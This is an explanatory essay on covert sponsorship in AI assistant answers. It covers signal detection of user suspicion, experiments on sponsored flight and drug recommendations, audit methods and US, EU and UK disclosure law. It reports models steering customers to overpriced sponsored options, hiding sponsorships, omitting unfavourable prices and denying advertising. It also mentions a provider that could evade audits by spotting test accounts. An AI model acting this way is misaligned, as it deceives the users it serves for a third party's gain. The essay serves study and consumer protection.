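Suspicious users often ask the company, which often denies what they suspect. Kelley Cotter studied such a dispute in *"Shadowbanning is not a thing"* (2021), using public posts and interviews with 17 Instagram influencers. The influencers believed they were being shadowbanned, meaning that their posts were quietly shown to fewer people, and Instagram denied that shadowbanning existed. Cotter calls it "black box gaslighting" when a platform exploits its authority over its algorithms to make users doubt what they know about those algorithms.

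Such disputes can persist because the two sides mean different things by the same word, as when programmers argued over whether Copilot's unpaid tips were ads. If the company then says only "not an ad", it will seem to deny what the user plainly saw, and the user may conclude that it is also hiding a payment.

Cotter's study doesn't show that the influencers were right about any particular post, since a dull post can also reach few people. The influencers could not see the ranking system, just as an assistant's users can't see its system prompt. A denial gave the influencers no new evidence, and it gave them another reason for resentment.

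### Skill and readiness to suspect

Someone who suspects every answer will catch every paid one, but this takes no skill. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say "yes".

Imagine that every answer gives the user some feeling of oddness. Influenced answers feel a little odder on average than clean ones, but the two ranges overlap. The user suspects payment whenever the feeling passes some threshold. A hit is a suspicion of an influenced answer, and a false alarm is a suspicion of a clean one. If the feelings in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the user's skill is

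d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A d′ (pronounced "d-prime") of 0 means that the user can't tell influenced answers from clean ones at all.

As an invented example, suppose users suspect 22% of influenced answers and 10% of clean ones. Then d′ = −0.77 − (−1.28) ≈ 0.5. If these users saw one influenced answer beside one clean answer, they would pick the influenced one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

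If a warning about hidden advertising raises the hit rate to 40% and the false alarm rate to 22%, then d′ = −0.25 − (−0.77) ≈ 0.5. The users catch nearly twice as much paid influence, but they are no better at telling it from clean answers. The warning has only lowered their threshold from 1.28 to 0.77 standard deviations above the average clean answer.

The invented hit rates are close to the shares of people who reported bias in the bookshop experiment with no warning or labels, and with both. But the researchers did not warn anyone whose assistant was neutral, so the false alarm rate after a warning is unknown. If it had stayed at 10%, d′ would have doubled to about 1. Skill probably did improve in that experiment, because the labels marked the books that were sponsored, which a general warning to watch out for advertising does not do.

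The difference between skill and readiness also helps to interpret the results of Khon, Johnson and Hang's *Lay Theories of Manipulation*. In five studies, 1,333 participants read descriptions of marketing tactics, some valid and some dubious, and judged how common or effective they were. People with a strong drive to make sense of their surroundings believed more in both kinds. In one of the studies, participants also took a test of either reading emotions from pictures of eyes or solving abstract puzzles. Those who did better believed less in the dubious tactics than those who did worse, but about as much in the valid ones.

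In signal detection terms, the drive to make sense of things acts like a lower threshold, while ability acts like skill. The evidence for the claim about ability is thin, since one of the two results only just reached the usual standard of significance (p = 0.050). The participants also judged descriptions of tactics, and believing in a dubious tactic is different from wrongly deciding that a particular vacuum recommendation was paid for, so the comparison with AI answers is only an analogy.

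Some suspicion may help people tell true statements from false ones, perhaps because it makes them pay attention. Panigyraki and Polyportis cite a 1990 study by McCornack and Levine in which moderately suspicious people were better at judging statements in recorded interviews. Those statements came from human speakers, whose voices and faces may have provided clues that an assistant's prose lacks.

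Training people to spot one trick can make them more vulnerable to another. In *Winning the Battle but Losing the War*, Wilson, Darke and Sengupta (2021) taught people to recognise illegitimate endorsers in ads, and those people were then more easily misled by a footnote in the same ad that restricted the offer. A user who has learned to watch for sponsors might similarly overlook an ordinary mistake about a product's battery.

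### What each mistake costs

Whether users should be more suspicious depends partly on how many answers are influenced. If 5% are, the invented figures give these results for 1,000 answers:

| | Influenced, suspected | Influenced, missed | Clean, suspected | Clean, trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 11 | 39 | 95 | 855 |
| After the warning | 20 | 30 | 209 | 741 |

The warning catches 9 more influenced answers but casts doubt on 114 more clean ones, so it does more good than harm only if missing an influenced answer is at least about 13 times as bad as suspecting a clean one. If half of all answers were influenced, the warning would catch 90 more of them and raise 60 more false alarms. It would then be worthwhile even if missing an influenced answer were slightly less harmful than suspecting a clean one. Outsiders don't know what proportion of any major assistant's answers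 is influenced.

The cost of a false suspicion depends on what the user does next. Suppose the dog owner spends a few minutes reading reviews and values that time at $2. At 5%, the warning is worthwhile if following a paid recommendation would cost them more than about $25. If they instead reject the recommendation and buy a vacuum that is worth $20 less to them, that threshold rises to about $250. A sponsored vacuum priced under $300 would have to be nearly useless to cause a loss that large.

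Checking the product is therefore usually better than guessing at the motive. A check also catches honest errors, which suspicion of payment does not. Seymour and colleagues found that participants often planned to check answers with a search engine, the same kind of source they believed Copilot was using. A search would reveal a false claim about a battery more reliably than it would reveal a bias that the assistant shares with the pages found.

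Some users will do neither and put off the decision. In three studies with brand advertising, Panigyraki and colleagues found that moderate suspicion made people postpone their judgement more than low or high suspicion did. Delay does little harm when a user is choosing a vacuum. It could do much more when a user puts off acting on a correct warning about a medicine because the warning seemed to favour a competing drug.

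Correct suspicion also helps less than the table implies, because people can recognise a motive and still be influenced. HKUST (2010) describes experiments in which a store leaflet flattered its readers. They recognised the motive and corrected their opinion of the store, but an underlying favourable impression remained. When they chose between coupons three days later, they tended to favour the store that had flattered them. A dog owner who dismisses a recommendation as an ad on Monday might still buy the vacuum on Thursday because they remember its name but have forgotten why they dismissed it.

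## What testing from outside can show

A user sees an assistant's answer but not the answer it would have given without a sponsor. A researcher can produce both by asking a model the same question hundreds of times, with and without a sponsor in its instructions. Researchers know a good deal from such experiments about what models do when told to favour a sponsor. They know much less about whether ChatGPT or any other assistant on the market does so, which requires testing the product itself. Software that could recognise an ad from a single answer would be quicker, but researchers have little reason to expect much from it.

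### Flights at twice the price

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models work as booking assistants for a travel site. The system prompt asked the model to prioritise a few airlines that paid the site a commission, but phrased this as a suggestion, so a model could put the customer first without disobeying. The customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai and could choose between two similar flights, but the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. The researchers drew the sponsoring airlines at random for every trial, so an airline's fame could not explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

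Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In a second experiment, the customer asked to book with a particular airline that had no deal with the site. The researchers counted how often the model brought up a sponsored flight anyway. When it did, they checked whether it described that flight more favourably and whether it left out the sponsorship.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Brought up a sponsored flight unasked | Described it more favourably | Did not disclose the sponsorship |
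|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 96% | 37% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 71% | 64% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 36% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 19% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 74% | 2% | 98% |

The last three columns are simple averages of the rates in Wu and colleagues' results tables. The 74% for Claude is less certain than the rest, because the paper's text gives lower figures than its table.

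The average rate of undisclosed sponsorship across all the models was 65%, ranging from 32% for Grok 3 to 98% for Claude. But Claude was the least likely of the five models in the table to recommend the expensive flight, and almost never praised that flight. A tester who judged bias by undisclosed sponsorship would have ranked Claude worst and the Grok models best, nearly the reverse of a ranking by how much the sponsor influenced their recommendations.

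The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, so checking the facts would not have exposed the sponsor. But some models left out the price when it made the sponsored flight look bad. Qwen3 Next did so in 24% of the replies that mentioned such a flight, and GPT-3.5 in 92%.

Claude persuaded many shoppers to choose sponsored books in the bookshop experiment, so its low rate with the sponsored flight does not mean that it resists sponsors in general. In the bookshop it was explicitly ordered to persuade, and the sponsored books cost shoppers little, whereas the sponsored flight cost the customer hundreds of dollars more. A model may resist a hint to overcharge someone but follow an order to sell something harmless.

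The ranking also changed with the task, so a good score in one scenario is a poor guide to the score in another. When a student asked for help with a maths problem and the sponsors were study services, every model solved the problem. GPT-5.1 never mentioned a sponsor, while Claude did in 25% of replies and Grok 4.1 Fast in 47%. When a customer in financial trouble asked for advice and the sponsors were payday lenders, whose short-term loans are very expensive, Claude recommended them in at most 1% of replies. Every other model tested, including GPT-5.1, recommended them more than 60% of the time.

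Even someone who read the system prompt could not always predict the result. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to act only in the customer's interest, the models often recommended the sponsored flight more than before, in some cases over 90% of the time.

### Richer customers, more sponsored flights

The models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of customers who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. To find out what the models were weighing, Wu and colleagues told them the customer's wealth and the site's commission, and fitted this formula:

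P(sponsored) = σ(α + β × (c₀ − c₁) ÷ w + γ × r × c₁)

Here c₁ is the price of the sponsored flight, c₀ the price of the other one, w the customer's wealth and r the commission rate. The function σ converts any number into a probability. β measures how much the model responds to the customer's loss, γ how much it responds to the site's gain, and α its general leaning towards the sponsor.

If the flights cost $1,350 and $600, the term that β multiplies is −750 ÷ 500 = −1.5 for a customer with $500. For one with $200,000, it is about −0.004, so the extra cost has little effect. Most models responded to the customer's wealth in this way, but responded less consistently to the commission.

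Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) later repeated this part with GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Just Ask for a Table*. The model recommended the sponsored flight in 10% to 15% of trials when customers had $500 and in 88% to 93% when they had $200,000, depending on the commission. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by five points at most. An auditor whose test accounts all seemed poor would therefore have reported far less paid influence than one whose accounts seemed rich.

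### Faults in the measuring equipment

Maier and colleagues also repeated the other experiments, but with only two of the original 23 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, plus ten models that anyone can download. On average, these ten recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. These results support the claim that many models will favour a sponsor when nudged, but they are not a check on the figures for Claude, Gemini, Grok or GPT-5.1. Companies have also released newer models since.

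Such experiments produce thousands of replies, so researchers usually have another language model, called a judge, classify them. When Maier and colleagues rebuilt the test from the published description, they ran into three faults that changed the results by tens of percentage points:

- They limited the judge to 64 tokens. One judge spent them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7% when they expected about 65%.
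- Some models put their answer in a field meant for reasoning. The software saved an empty reply, and the judge never saw the answer.
- The judge read the tested model's private reasoning along with its reply. The reasoning repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt, and the judge counted that as telling the customer. The rate of concealed sponsorship came out at 3%, compared with about 96% in the original.

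The choice of judge still mattered after all three faults were corrected. On the same 1,000 replies, GPT-4o counted 47% as recommending the sponsored flight, the open model gpt-oss-120b counted 65%, and GPT-4o mini counted 71%. The rate of concealed sponsorship was 5% with gpt-oss-120b as judge and 33% with GPT-4o. A rate from any single judge could therefore be off by 20 points or more, although comparisons made with the same judge are more reliable.

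One of the replication's successes may also be weaker than it looks. Maier and colleagues report an α of 0.81 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, close to Wu and colleagues' 0.86, but the two numbers are probably on different scales. All of Wu and colleagues' values for α lie between 0 and 1, and for Claude with reasoning they report zero for α, β and γ. In the formula, three zeros would mean that Claude recommended the sponsored flight exactly half the time, but it recommended that flight less often. Their α therefore looks like a probability. An α of 0.81 in the formula corresponds to a probability of 69%, which would be the figure to compare with their 86%. The finding that wealth matters much more than commission does not depend on this comparison.

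### Asking for a comparison table

Maier and colleagues then tested what a customer could do about the slant. They added one of four short requests to the customer's message:

| Request | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser, not the site's | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
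| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The request for a table almost eliminated the sponsored recommendations, and this result held with all three judges. The paper's title credits the table, but the request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and nobody tested a table without that instruction. The sponsored flight always cost about twice as much, so the instruction nearly determines the answer, and it worked almost as well without a table.

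The dog owner could ask for a table of robot vacuums with prices, suction and noise levels. This would probably help, since a table makes it harder to praise one product and barely describe another. But the flight customer's assistant had only two flights to list, while an assistant choosing among hundreds of vacuums could leave a rival out of the table. Price also wouldn't usually settle the choice, because few buyers simply want the cheapest vacuum.

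### When an ad is merely present

In these experiments, the model was told to favour a sponsor. Mahmud Omar, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested whether an ad could influence a model without that instruction. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes their study, which they published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. They gave 12 models 33 clinical cases written by physicians, either alone or right after a real, clearly labelled drug ad. The patient's details and the treatment options were the same with and without the ad.

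Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the ad and 47.6% with it. This comparison follows Qiu and Mei's definition and puts the ad's influence at 12.6 percentage points. In four cases, models went from never choosing the advertised drug to always choosing it.

The ads did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs. They often shifted recommendations from one suitable treatment to another, so a doctor reading a single such answer would have found nothing wrong. In a subset of written answers, the models mentioned the ad 29.9% of the time but repeated its claims more often.

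A provider could therefore slant its answers without meaning to, just by letting ads into the text the model reads. According to OpenAI, a separate system chooses ChatGPT's ads and adds nothing to the text used to write the answer, so the drug study is not evidence about ChatGPT. The study does show the kind of slant that this separation would prevent if it works as described.

### Ads in the tools that agents call

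Ads do reach the model through another route, the outside tools that AI agents call. An AI agent is an assistant that carries out tasks for its user, and it often uses such tools to search shops or compare prices. Many tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for these calls. The model reads the tool's reply, including any ads in it.

In November 2026, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (*Ads for Agents*, 2026) searched for such ads on 101,363 open MCP servers, the programs that provide these tools, and found evidence of them on 579 (0.57%). Among 122,656 tool packages that users install on their own machines, 52 contained ads. These are minimum figures, because nearly 160,000 more servers required a login. They also don't measure how often each server is used, so one popular shopping tool with ads could matter more than a thousand obscure ones without.

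Of the 6,499 ads the researchers examined, 9.3% carried an explicit label such as "Sponsored", and 30.0% named the advertiser. About 65% of the links hid their destination, most often behind a redirect on the tool operator's own site. Pouryousef and colleagues cite other experiments which found that agents are less likely to choose an item labelled as sponsored, so an operator that wants the commission has a reason to leave the label out.

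Most of the ads that the researchers could trace to an operator were affiliate links, which earn the operator a commission if the user buys. Such a link doesn't prove influence, because the operator may have attached it to a product that the search would have returned anyway. The researchers found only nine servers where the operator had inserted sponsored items. Either way, the money goes to the tool's operator, and the company that runs the assistant may not know about it.

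The ads also varied with the user's question. The researchers compared lists of ads using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. It averaged 0.94 when they repeated a query, meaning the ads were almost the same. It fell by 0.40 when they kept the topic but asked as a buyer, for example by adding "buy" and "online". An auditor who asks only general questions could therefore miss the ads that shoppers get.

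The researchers did not test how often an ad or its label carries over from the tool's reply to the answer that the user reads. The model receives the label only as text and can leave it out.

A shopping agent could also steer a customer through the questions it asks, the subject of *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*. Suppose the agent asks the dog owner about carpets and suction but never about noise, and then recommends a powerful, loud vacuum made by a sponsor. The recommendation follows reasonably from the dog owner's answers. A tester who gave the agent a complete list of requirements at the start would miss the problem, because the agent influenced the customer by not asking about noise.

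### What auditors have measured in ChatGPT

OpenAI says its ads "don't change ChatGPT answers", and its page about the ads still had that line at the top in August 2026. That month, Emma Lurie and three colleagues published *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, the first detailed study of them. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they created 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and ethnic groups, and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers in more than 127,000 conversations.

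Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to see ads. The odds of seeing one were 2% lower for each additional $1,000 of median household income. If that held across the whole range, the odds would be nearly two thirds lower with an extra $50,000 (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The study can't show why. Advertisers might have targeted the poorer accounts, or the simulated conversations might have differed.

The researchers also found that the ads were clearly separate from the text of the answers, which supports OpenAI's promise about where ads appear. The study measured the ads and who saw them, so it didn't test whether ads change the answers. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), a Brookings Institution article, also examines who sees ads on the free and low-cost tiers.

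In November, Pouryousef and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other audit of ads in a working chatbot. So apparently no one has yet done the most direct test of OpenAI's promise, which is to compare ChatGPT's answers with and without ads.

*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) notes that users of OpenAI's free tier can avoid ads by accepting fewer messages a day, which makes the following test possible. A tester could open several hundred free accounts, turn ads off in a randomly chosen half, ask every account the same shopping questions and count how often each half's answers recommend companies that advertise. This would be a better comparison than one between free and paid accounts, because both halves would be on the same tier.

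Even this test would miss a sponsor's influence on the fine-tuning, or on a line in the system prompt that every free user gets, because both halves would receive the same slanted answers. To catch that, the tester could track whether a brand's share rises when it starts advertising and falls when it stops, compared with brands that never advertise. But a company that starts advertising in ChatGPT may also launch a new product or a television campaign that month, and web search would pick up the publicity, which could also raise the brand's share.

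### Testing the product instead of the model

Most experiments on sponsorship use an API, a connection that lets software developers send questions directly to a model. ChatGPT's users get a product that adds its own instructions, search tools and memory to the model. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) tested how well API answers represent the answers chatbot users get. They submitted 117 product questions that real people had typed into chatbots, three times each, to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini chatbot, OpenAI's and Google's APIs, and Google Search.

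The researchers sent each question to the API right after capturing ChatGPT's answer, but the two answers shared on average only 12.0% of their source websites. Part of that gap is ordinary variation, since two runs of the same question in ChatGPT shared only 26.0%. But the API also cited manufacturers more often, while ChatGPT relied more on technology magazines. For Gemini, the API and the chatbot shared 14.8% of websites, compared with 29.8% between two runs of the chatbot. Testing through the API could therefore miss a slant that users see, or find one that they don't.

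The recommendations also changed from run to run. The average Jaccard similarity between the products in two ChatGPT answers to the same question was 0.18. The true figure is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Based on the earlier arithmetic, a tester needs thousands of answers to find a small slant amid this much variation. Websites make it hard to collect answers automatically.

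Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did not compare answers with and without ads. They used ChatGPT without logging in, but OpenAI's original ad test covered only logged-in users. Their study shows how an auditor should collect answers, but not whether anyone has paid to influence them.

### Recognising an ad from the text

Software can recognise web ads because most come from known addresses. Many ad blockers use EasyList, a public list of these addresses. When Pouryousef and colleagues checked it against the 6,499 ad links from MCP tools, it matched 4.5%. Many of the links began on the tool operator's own site or led straight to a shop, so blocking those addresses would also block ordinary content.

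A paid recommendation in an answer may have no link, which leaves only the wording to examine. Language models can classify the wording, but in the replication of the flight experiment, two of them differed considerably on whether the same replies concealed a sponsorship. They also had an advantage over an ordinary user, because the replies came from an experiment in which the sponsor and what it was selling were already known.

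Pouryousef and colleagues had more success. Two independent passes by language models agreed on 68 of the 76 tool packages in which either found ads. But the models were reading code, where they could find affiliate identifiers and the names of ad networks. A recommendation such as "this one handles dog hair best" contains no such markers.

Enthusiastic wording is also a poor sign of paid influence. When ChatGPT recommended products in Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' test, it stated a personal preference in 79% of its answers, with phrases like "my pick", and called a product the best in 73%. Gemini stated a preference in only 7%. A detector trained to treat sales talk as advertising would flag most of ChatGPT's ordinary recommendations and miss a slanted answer written in Gemini's more restrained style.

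A detector could do well on ads that resemble its training examples but fail when a sponsor changes the style. A sponsor could also run draft answers through the detector and keep only those that pass. At most, a detector can find promotion, which doesn't show that anyone paid for it. An unpaid recommendation can be just as promotional, and a paid one can be sensible, as in the drug study, where the payment would have bought a choice between two suitable medicines.

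### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a tester runs the experiment with free accounts, collects 1,000 answers about vacuums from each half, and finds Brand A in 22% of both. The margin of error on the difference is about 3.6 percentage points, so a nine-point effect is very unlikely, but a sponsor could still be gaining two or three points. Similarly, Maier and colleagues saw no sponsored recommendations in 200 trials with the table request, but the true rate could still have been as high as 1.5%.

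A clean result also applies only to the conditions the tester tried. The same assistant might favour a sponsor when the user seems wealthy, has a long history with it or is about to buy, or it might begin favouring one after the test. A provider that wanted to cheat could identify accounts that ask hundreds of shopping questions without buying anything, and give them unslanted answers. The test would also miss a preference that both halves share. Finding that might require access to the model itself.

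A nine-point difference between the halves would be strong evidence that ads were affecting the answers, since the tester assigned the accounts at random and changed only the ad setting. OpenAI would have to explain how this was happening, but the difference wouldn't show that anyone intended it. The drug study produced a larger shift just by placing an ad where the model could read it, and a software fault could do the same.

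### Asking the assistant whether it is sponsored

The easiest test is to ask the assistant, but the chatbot in Tang and colleagues' experiment denied its advertising, and ChatGPT gave an AdExchanger reporter a wrong explanation of its ads. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked ChatGPT which model it was running on, they could not confirm the name it gave.

A model can report only what is in its context or what it learned in training. If the system prompt names a sponsor, the model could disclose it, but the same prompt may instruct it not to. If a payment changed the order of the search results, the model receives only the results. If it changed the fine-tuning, the model may have the preference without any record of where it came from. A provider's contracts are normally in neither the context nor the training data, but a model asked about them will still produce a fluent answer.

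Suppose 97% of unsponsored assistants and 90% of sponsored ones would deny being sponsored. A user who thought there was a 14% chance that an assistant was sponsored should lower it to 13% after a denial. An admission would raise it to about 35%. The assistant would still probably be unsponsored, because unsponsored assistants are much more common and a few of them would confess by mistake.

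## Disclosure rules and what a label can tell the user

An outside tester may need thousands of answers to detect a small slant, but a provider already knows whether anyone has paid it. Consumer laws in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom require businesses to disclose many such payments. Lawmakers and regulators wrote most of these rules with newspapers, search engines and influencers in mind, so applying them to an AI assistant takes some interpretation.

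### Paid recommendations under American law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban and set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it would probably affect their choices about a product. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements*, issued in 2015, applies this test to advertising that looks like something else. The FTC considers the "net impression" an ad gives, so a page may still be deceptive even if it includes a truthful line in small print.

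FTC staff told search engines in 2002 that people expect results to be ranked by relevance, not payment. The Commission endorsed that view in the 2015 statement and concluded that hiding paid ranking is deceptive. An assistant that picks one vacuum from hundreds does much the same job as a search engine, and its users see even fewer of the alternatives. The statement applies to every medium, so a provider that sold places in its answers would struggle to argue that it didn't have to tell users.

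Labeling an ad "advertisement" is not always enough to prevent deception. In 1967 the FTC considered a newspaper column that advertised local restaurants but read like a feature article. It recommended a clear "ADVERTISEMENT" caption, but warned that some ads copy the news so closely that the caption becomes "meaningless". The FTC also cites a 1976 case, in which encyclopedia sellers got into people's homes by posing as researchers, for the principle that a deceptive first contact can break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. An AI provider that revealed a sponsor only at checkout might also break the law.

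The FTC's Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, cover recommendations that consumers take as someone's own opinion and not the advertiser's. They require clear disclosure of any connection between the recommender and the seller, such as a commission, that the audience wouldn't expect and that could change how far people trust the recommendation. The guides also cover endorsers that only appear to be a person or an institution, which could include a chatbot. They explain how the FTC interprets section 5 of the FTC Act but are not themselves binding law.

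The closest precedent for a paid assistant is the FTC's 2020 case against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. LendEDU told readers that its rankings were objective and unaffected by payments, but the FTC alleged that it sold the positions to the highest bidders. LendEDU settled for $350,000 without admitting the allegations. Because the FTC challenged the claim of independence as false, it did not have to show that the top-ranked loans were bad.

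A provider can also mislead users without an outside sponsor. An FTC rule in force since October 2024 bars a business from passing off a website or organisation it controls as a source of independent opinions about a category of products that includes its own. The rule might cover an assistant that quietly favoured its provider's products if the provider presented it as independent.

### Whether a mistake can break the law

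Neither part of the FTC's deception test mentions intent, and American courts have held that the agency does not have to prove it. A company's state of mind matters more when the FTC seeks money. To collect a civil penalty for breaking one of its rules, for example, the agency has to show that the company knew, or should have known, that its conduct was unlawful.

An unpaid mistake can therefore be deceptive. If a shop's own assistant wrongly tells the dog owner that a vacuum has a pet-hair filter, the shop has made a false claim about something it sells. The FTC would have a weaker case if ChatGPT made the same mistake about a vacuum in which OpenAI has no stake. The FTC limits its 2015 statement to commercial speech, and an honest mistake about another company's product may not be commercial speech. A payment would make it much easier to argue that the recommendation was advertising. So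 whether the FTC has a case can depend on payment, even though payment isn't part of the test for deception.

Providers take a bigger legal risk when they make claims about their own products. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. A test cited by the agency put the figure at 53%. The case did not depend on any sponsor. OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers is also a factual claim to consumers. If a software fault let ads affect the answers, the FTC could call the promise deceptive even if nobody at OpenAI intended it.

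The FTC has to prove its case, but it can demand contracts and emails before it sues. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so OpenAI should already have evidence for its promise. The dog owner can't demand any of this evidence or sue under the FTC Act, though many state consumer laws allow private lawsuits.

### European and British rules

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, bans misleading statements and omissions and lists practices that are always unlawful. One is using editorial content to promote a product without making clear that a trader paid for the promotion. In 2019 the EU added the practice of providing search results without disclosing paid advertisements or payment for a higher ranking. It defined ranking as the relative prominence a trader gives to products, whatever technology is used, and this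 definition fits an assistant's recommendations well.

Payment for promotion need not be money. In *Peek & Cloppenburg* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that free use of a retailer's photographs could count as payment for promotion in a magazine, provided the two were linked. If Target had given OpenAI some other valuable benefit in return for visibility in ChatGPT, the statement that there was "no financial component" would not be enough to show that the visibility was unpaid under EU law.

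These bans may not cover every answer. A recommendation based on a web search resembles a search result, but one that comes entirely from the model's training is harder to classify as one. In *RLvS* (2013), the court held that the directive could not be used against a newspaper publisher that had printed sponsored articles without the required label, because the articles promoted other companies' products. An assistant's provider might try the same defence, but it would be weaker against the newer ban on undisclosed paid ranking, which is aimed at whoever provides the search results.

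The EU's Digital Services Act has stricter rules for advertising on online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces. For each ad, the platform must show that it is an ad, on whose behalf it appears, who paid for it if that was someone else, and the main reasons the user is seeing it. These rules may not cover a chatbot that writes private answers, because the law defines an online platform as a service that stores information from its users and spreads it to the public. Search engines are a separate category, and only the largest must keep a public archive of the ads they show.

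Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers other kinds of disclosure. Providers must tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and mark generated text, images and sound so that software can detect them. Further duties apply to deepfakes and to some published texts on matters of public interest. None of these rules requires a provider to tell users who paid for a recommendation, so it could sell every place in its answers and still comply with Article 50. The Act also bans manipulative AI techniques that distort people's decisions, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Steering someone towards a slightly worse vacuum cleaner is very unlikely to cause harm on that scale.

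In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the national version of the EU directive in April 2025. It keeps the ban on unlabelled paid editorial content and lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without first going to court. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which the advertising industry funds, separately requires marketing to be easy to recognise.

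When a brand pays an influencer, Britain's ASA generally treats the post as an advertorial only if the brand also had some control over its content, while the CMA expects the influencer to disclose the payment either way. If a sponsor paid for more mentions by an assistant but never saw or approved the answers, the CMA's approach would call for disclosure, but the ASA's generally would not treat the answers as advertorials.

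### Error and influence in the two kinds of rule

European law can also punish an honest mistake. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company told a customer the wrong end date for a billing period, so the customer paid for two services at once. The Court of Justice held that this was a misleading practice even though it was unintentional and affected only one person. A provider that gave one subscriber false information about the subscription would be in a similar position. As in the US, it is less clear whether a mistake about an unrelated company's vacuum counts, because the directive covers conduct connected with promoting or selling a product.

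Some rules thus concern misleading information whatever its cause, while others apply only when somebody has paid:

| Rule | What breaks it | Is payment necessary? | Is intent necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, section 5 (deception) | Misleading consumers on something material | No | No |
| EU directive, general rules | Misleading statements or omissions that could change a purchase | No | No |
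| EU directive, paid content and ranking | Failing to disclose the payment | Yes | No |
| Digital Services Act, platform ads | Failing to identify the ad or who is behind it | Yes | No |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Failing to disclose or mark the use of AI | No | No |

In Europe too, the authority normally has to show that a payment existed. But the 2005 directive requires member states to allow courts and regulators to demand evidence for a trader's factual claims, and to treat a claim as inaccurate if the trader can't support it. If a regulator challenged a provider's statement that sponsors did not affect its answers, the provider could lose because it lacked evidence for the statement.

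### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) keeps the directive's general rules and its list of banned practices, so the bans on unlabelled paid content and undisclosed paid ranking would remain. The main change would be in how those bans are enforced. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission could investigate large cross-border cases itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. When the proposal came out, the European Parliament and the Council of member states had not yet taken positions on it. The rules would apply 12 months after entering into force.

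One article would narrow the gap left by the Digital Services Act by banning online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The ban would apply to any trader with an online interface, so a provider could not escape it by arguing that its chatbot isn't a platform. Another article would make influencers mark every paid post as an "advertisement" or a "commercial collaboration". It defines influencers as traders who use their popularity with an audience to promote products for payment. ChatGPT is popular enough to meet that part of the definition, but the drafters apparently meant it to cover people.

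The proposal also has rules for AI agents that make purchases, which Dolejš describes for the Czech trade press in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. The rules cover software that can make decisions and take legally binding actions without human involvement. A consumer using such an agent for the first time would choose whether to confirm every contract, only certain kinds or none. An information duty is meant to stop agents from becoming "double agents". The lawyer Christoph Busch, whose research the Commission drew on, considers these articles the most innovative in the proposal.

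An assistant that recommends a vacuum but leaves the dog owner to buy it seems to fall outside the definition, although most of the influence discussed so far happens at the recommendation stage. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) left open whether the proposal would protect consumers well in relation to AI agents.

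### Where the label would go

The argument for labels is that users can discount advice if they know a sponsor has paid for it. This works only if the provider knows about the payment and labels the paid advice, and if users read the label and discount the advice by the right amount.

An ad card below an answer is easy to label because it is separate from the answer. A paid line in the system prompt is harder to label because, throughout the answer, it changes how often the assistant mentions a brand and how it describes the alternatives. Omissions are harder still, because if a sponsor has paid to have a rival's vacuum left out, there is no text about that vacuum to label.

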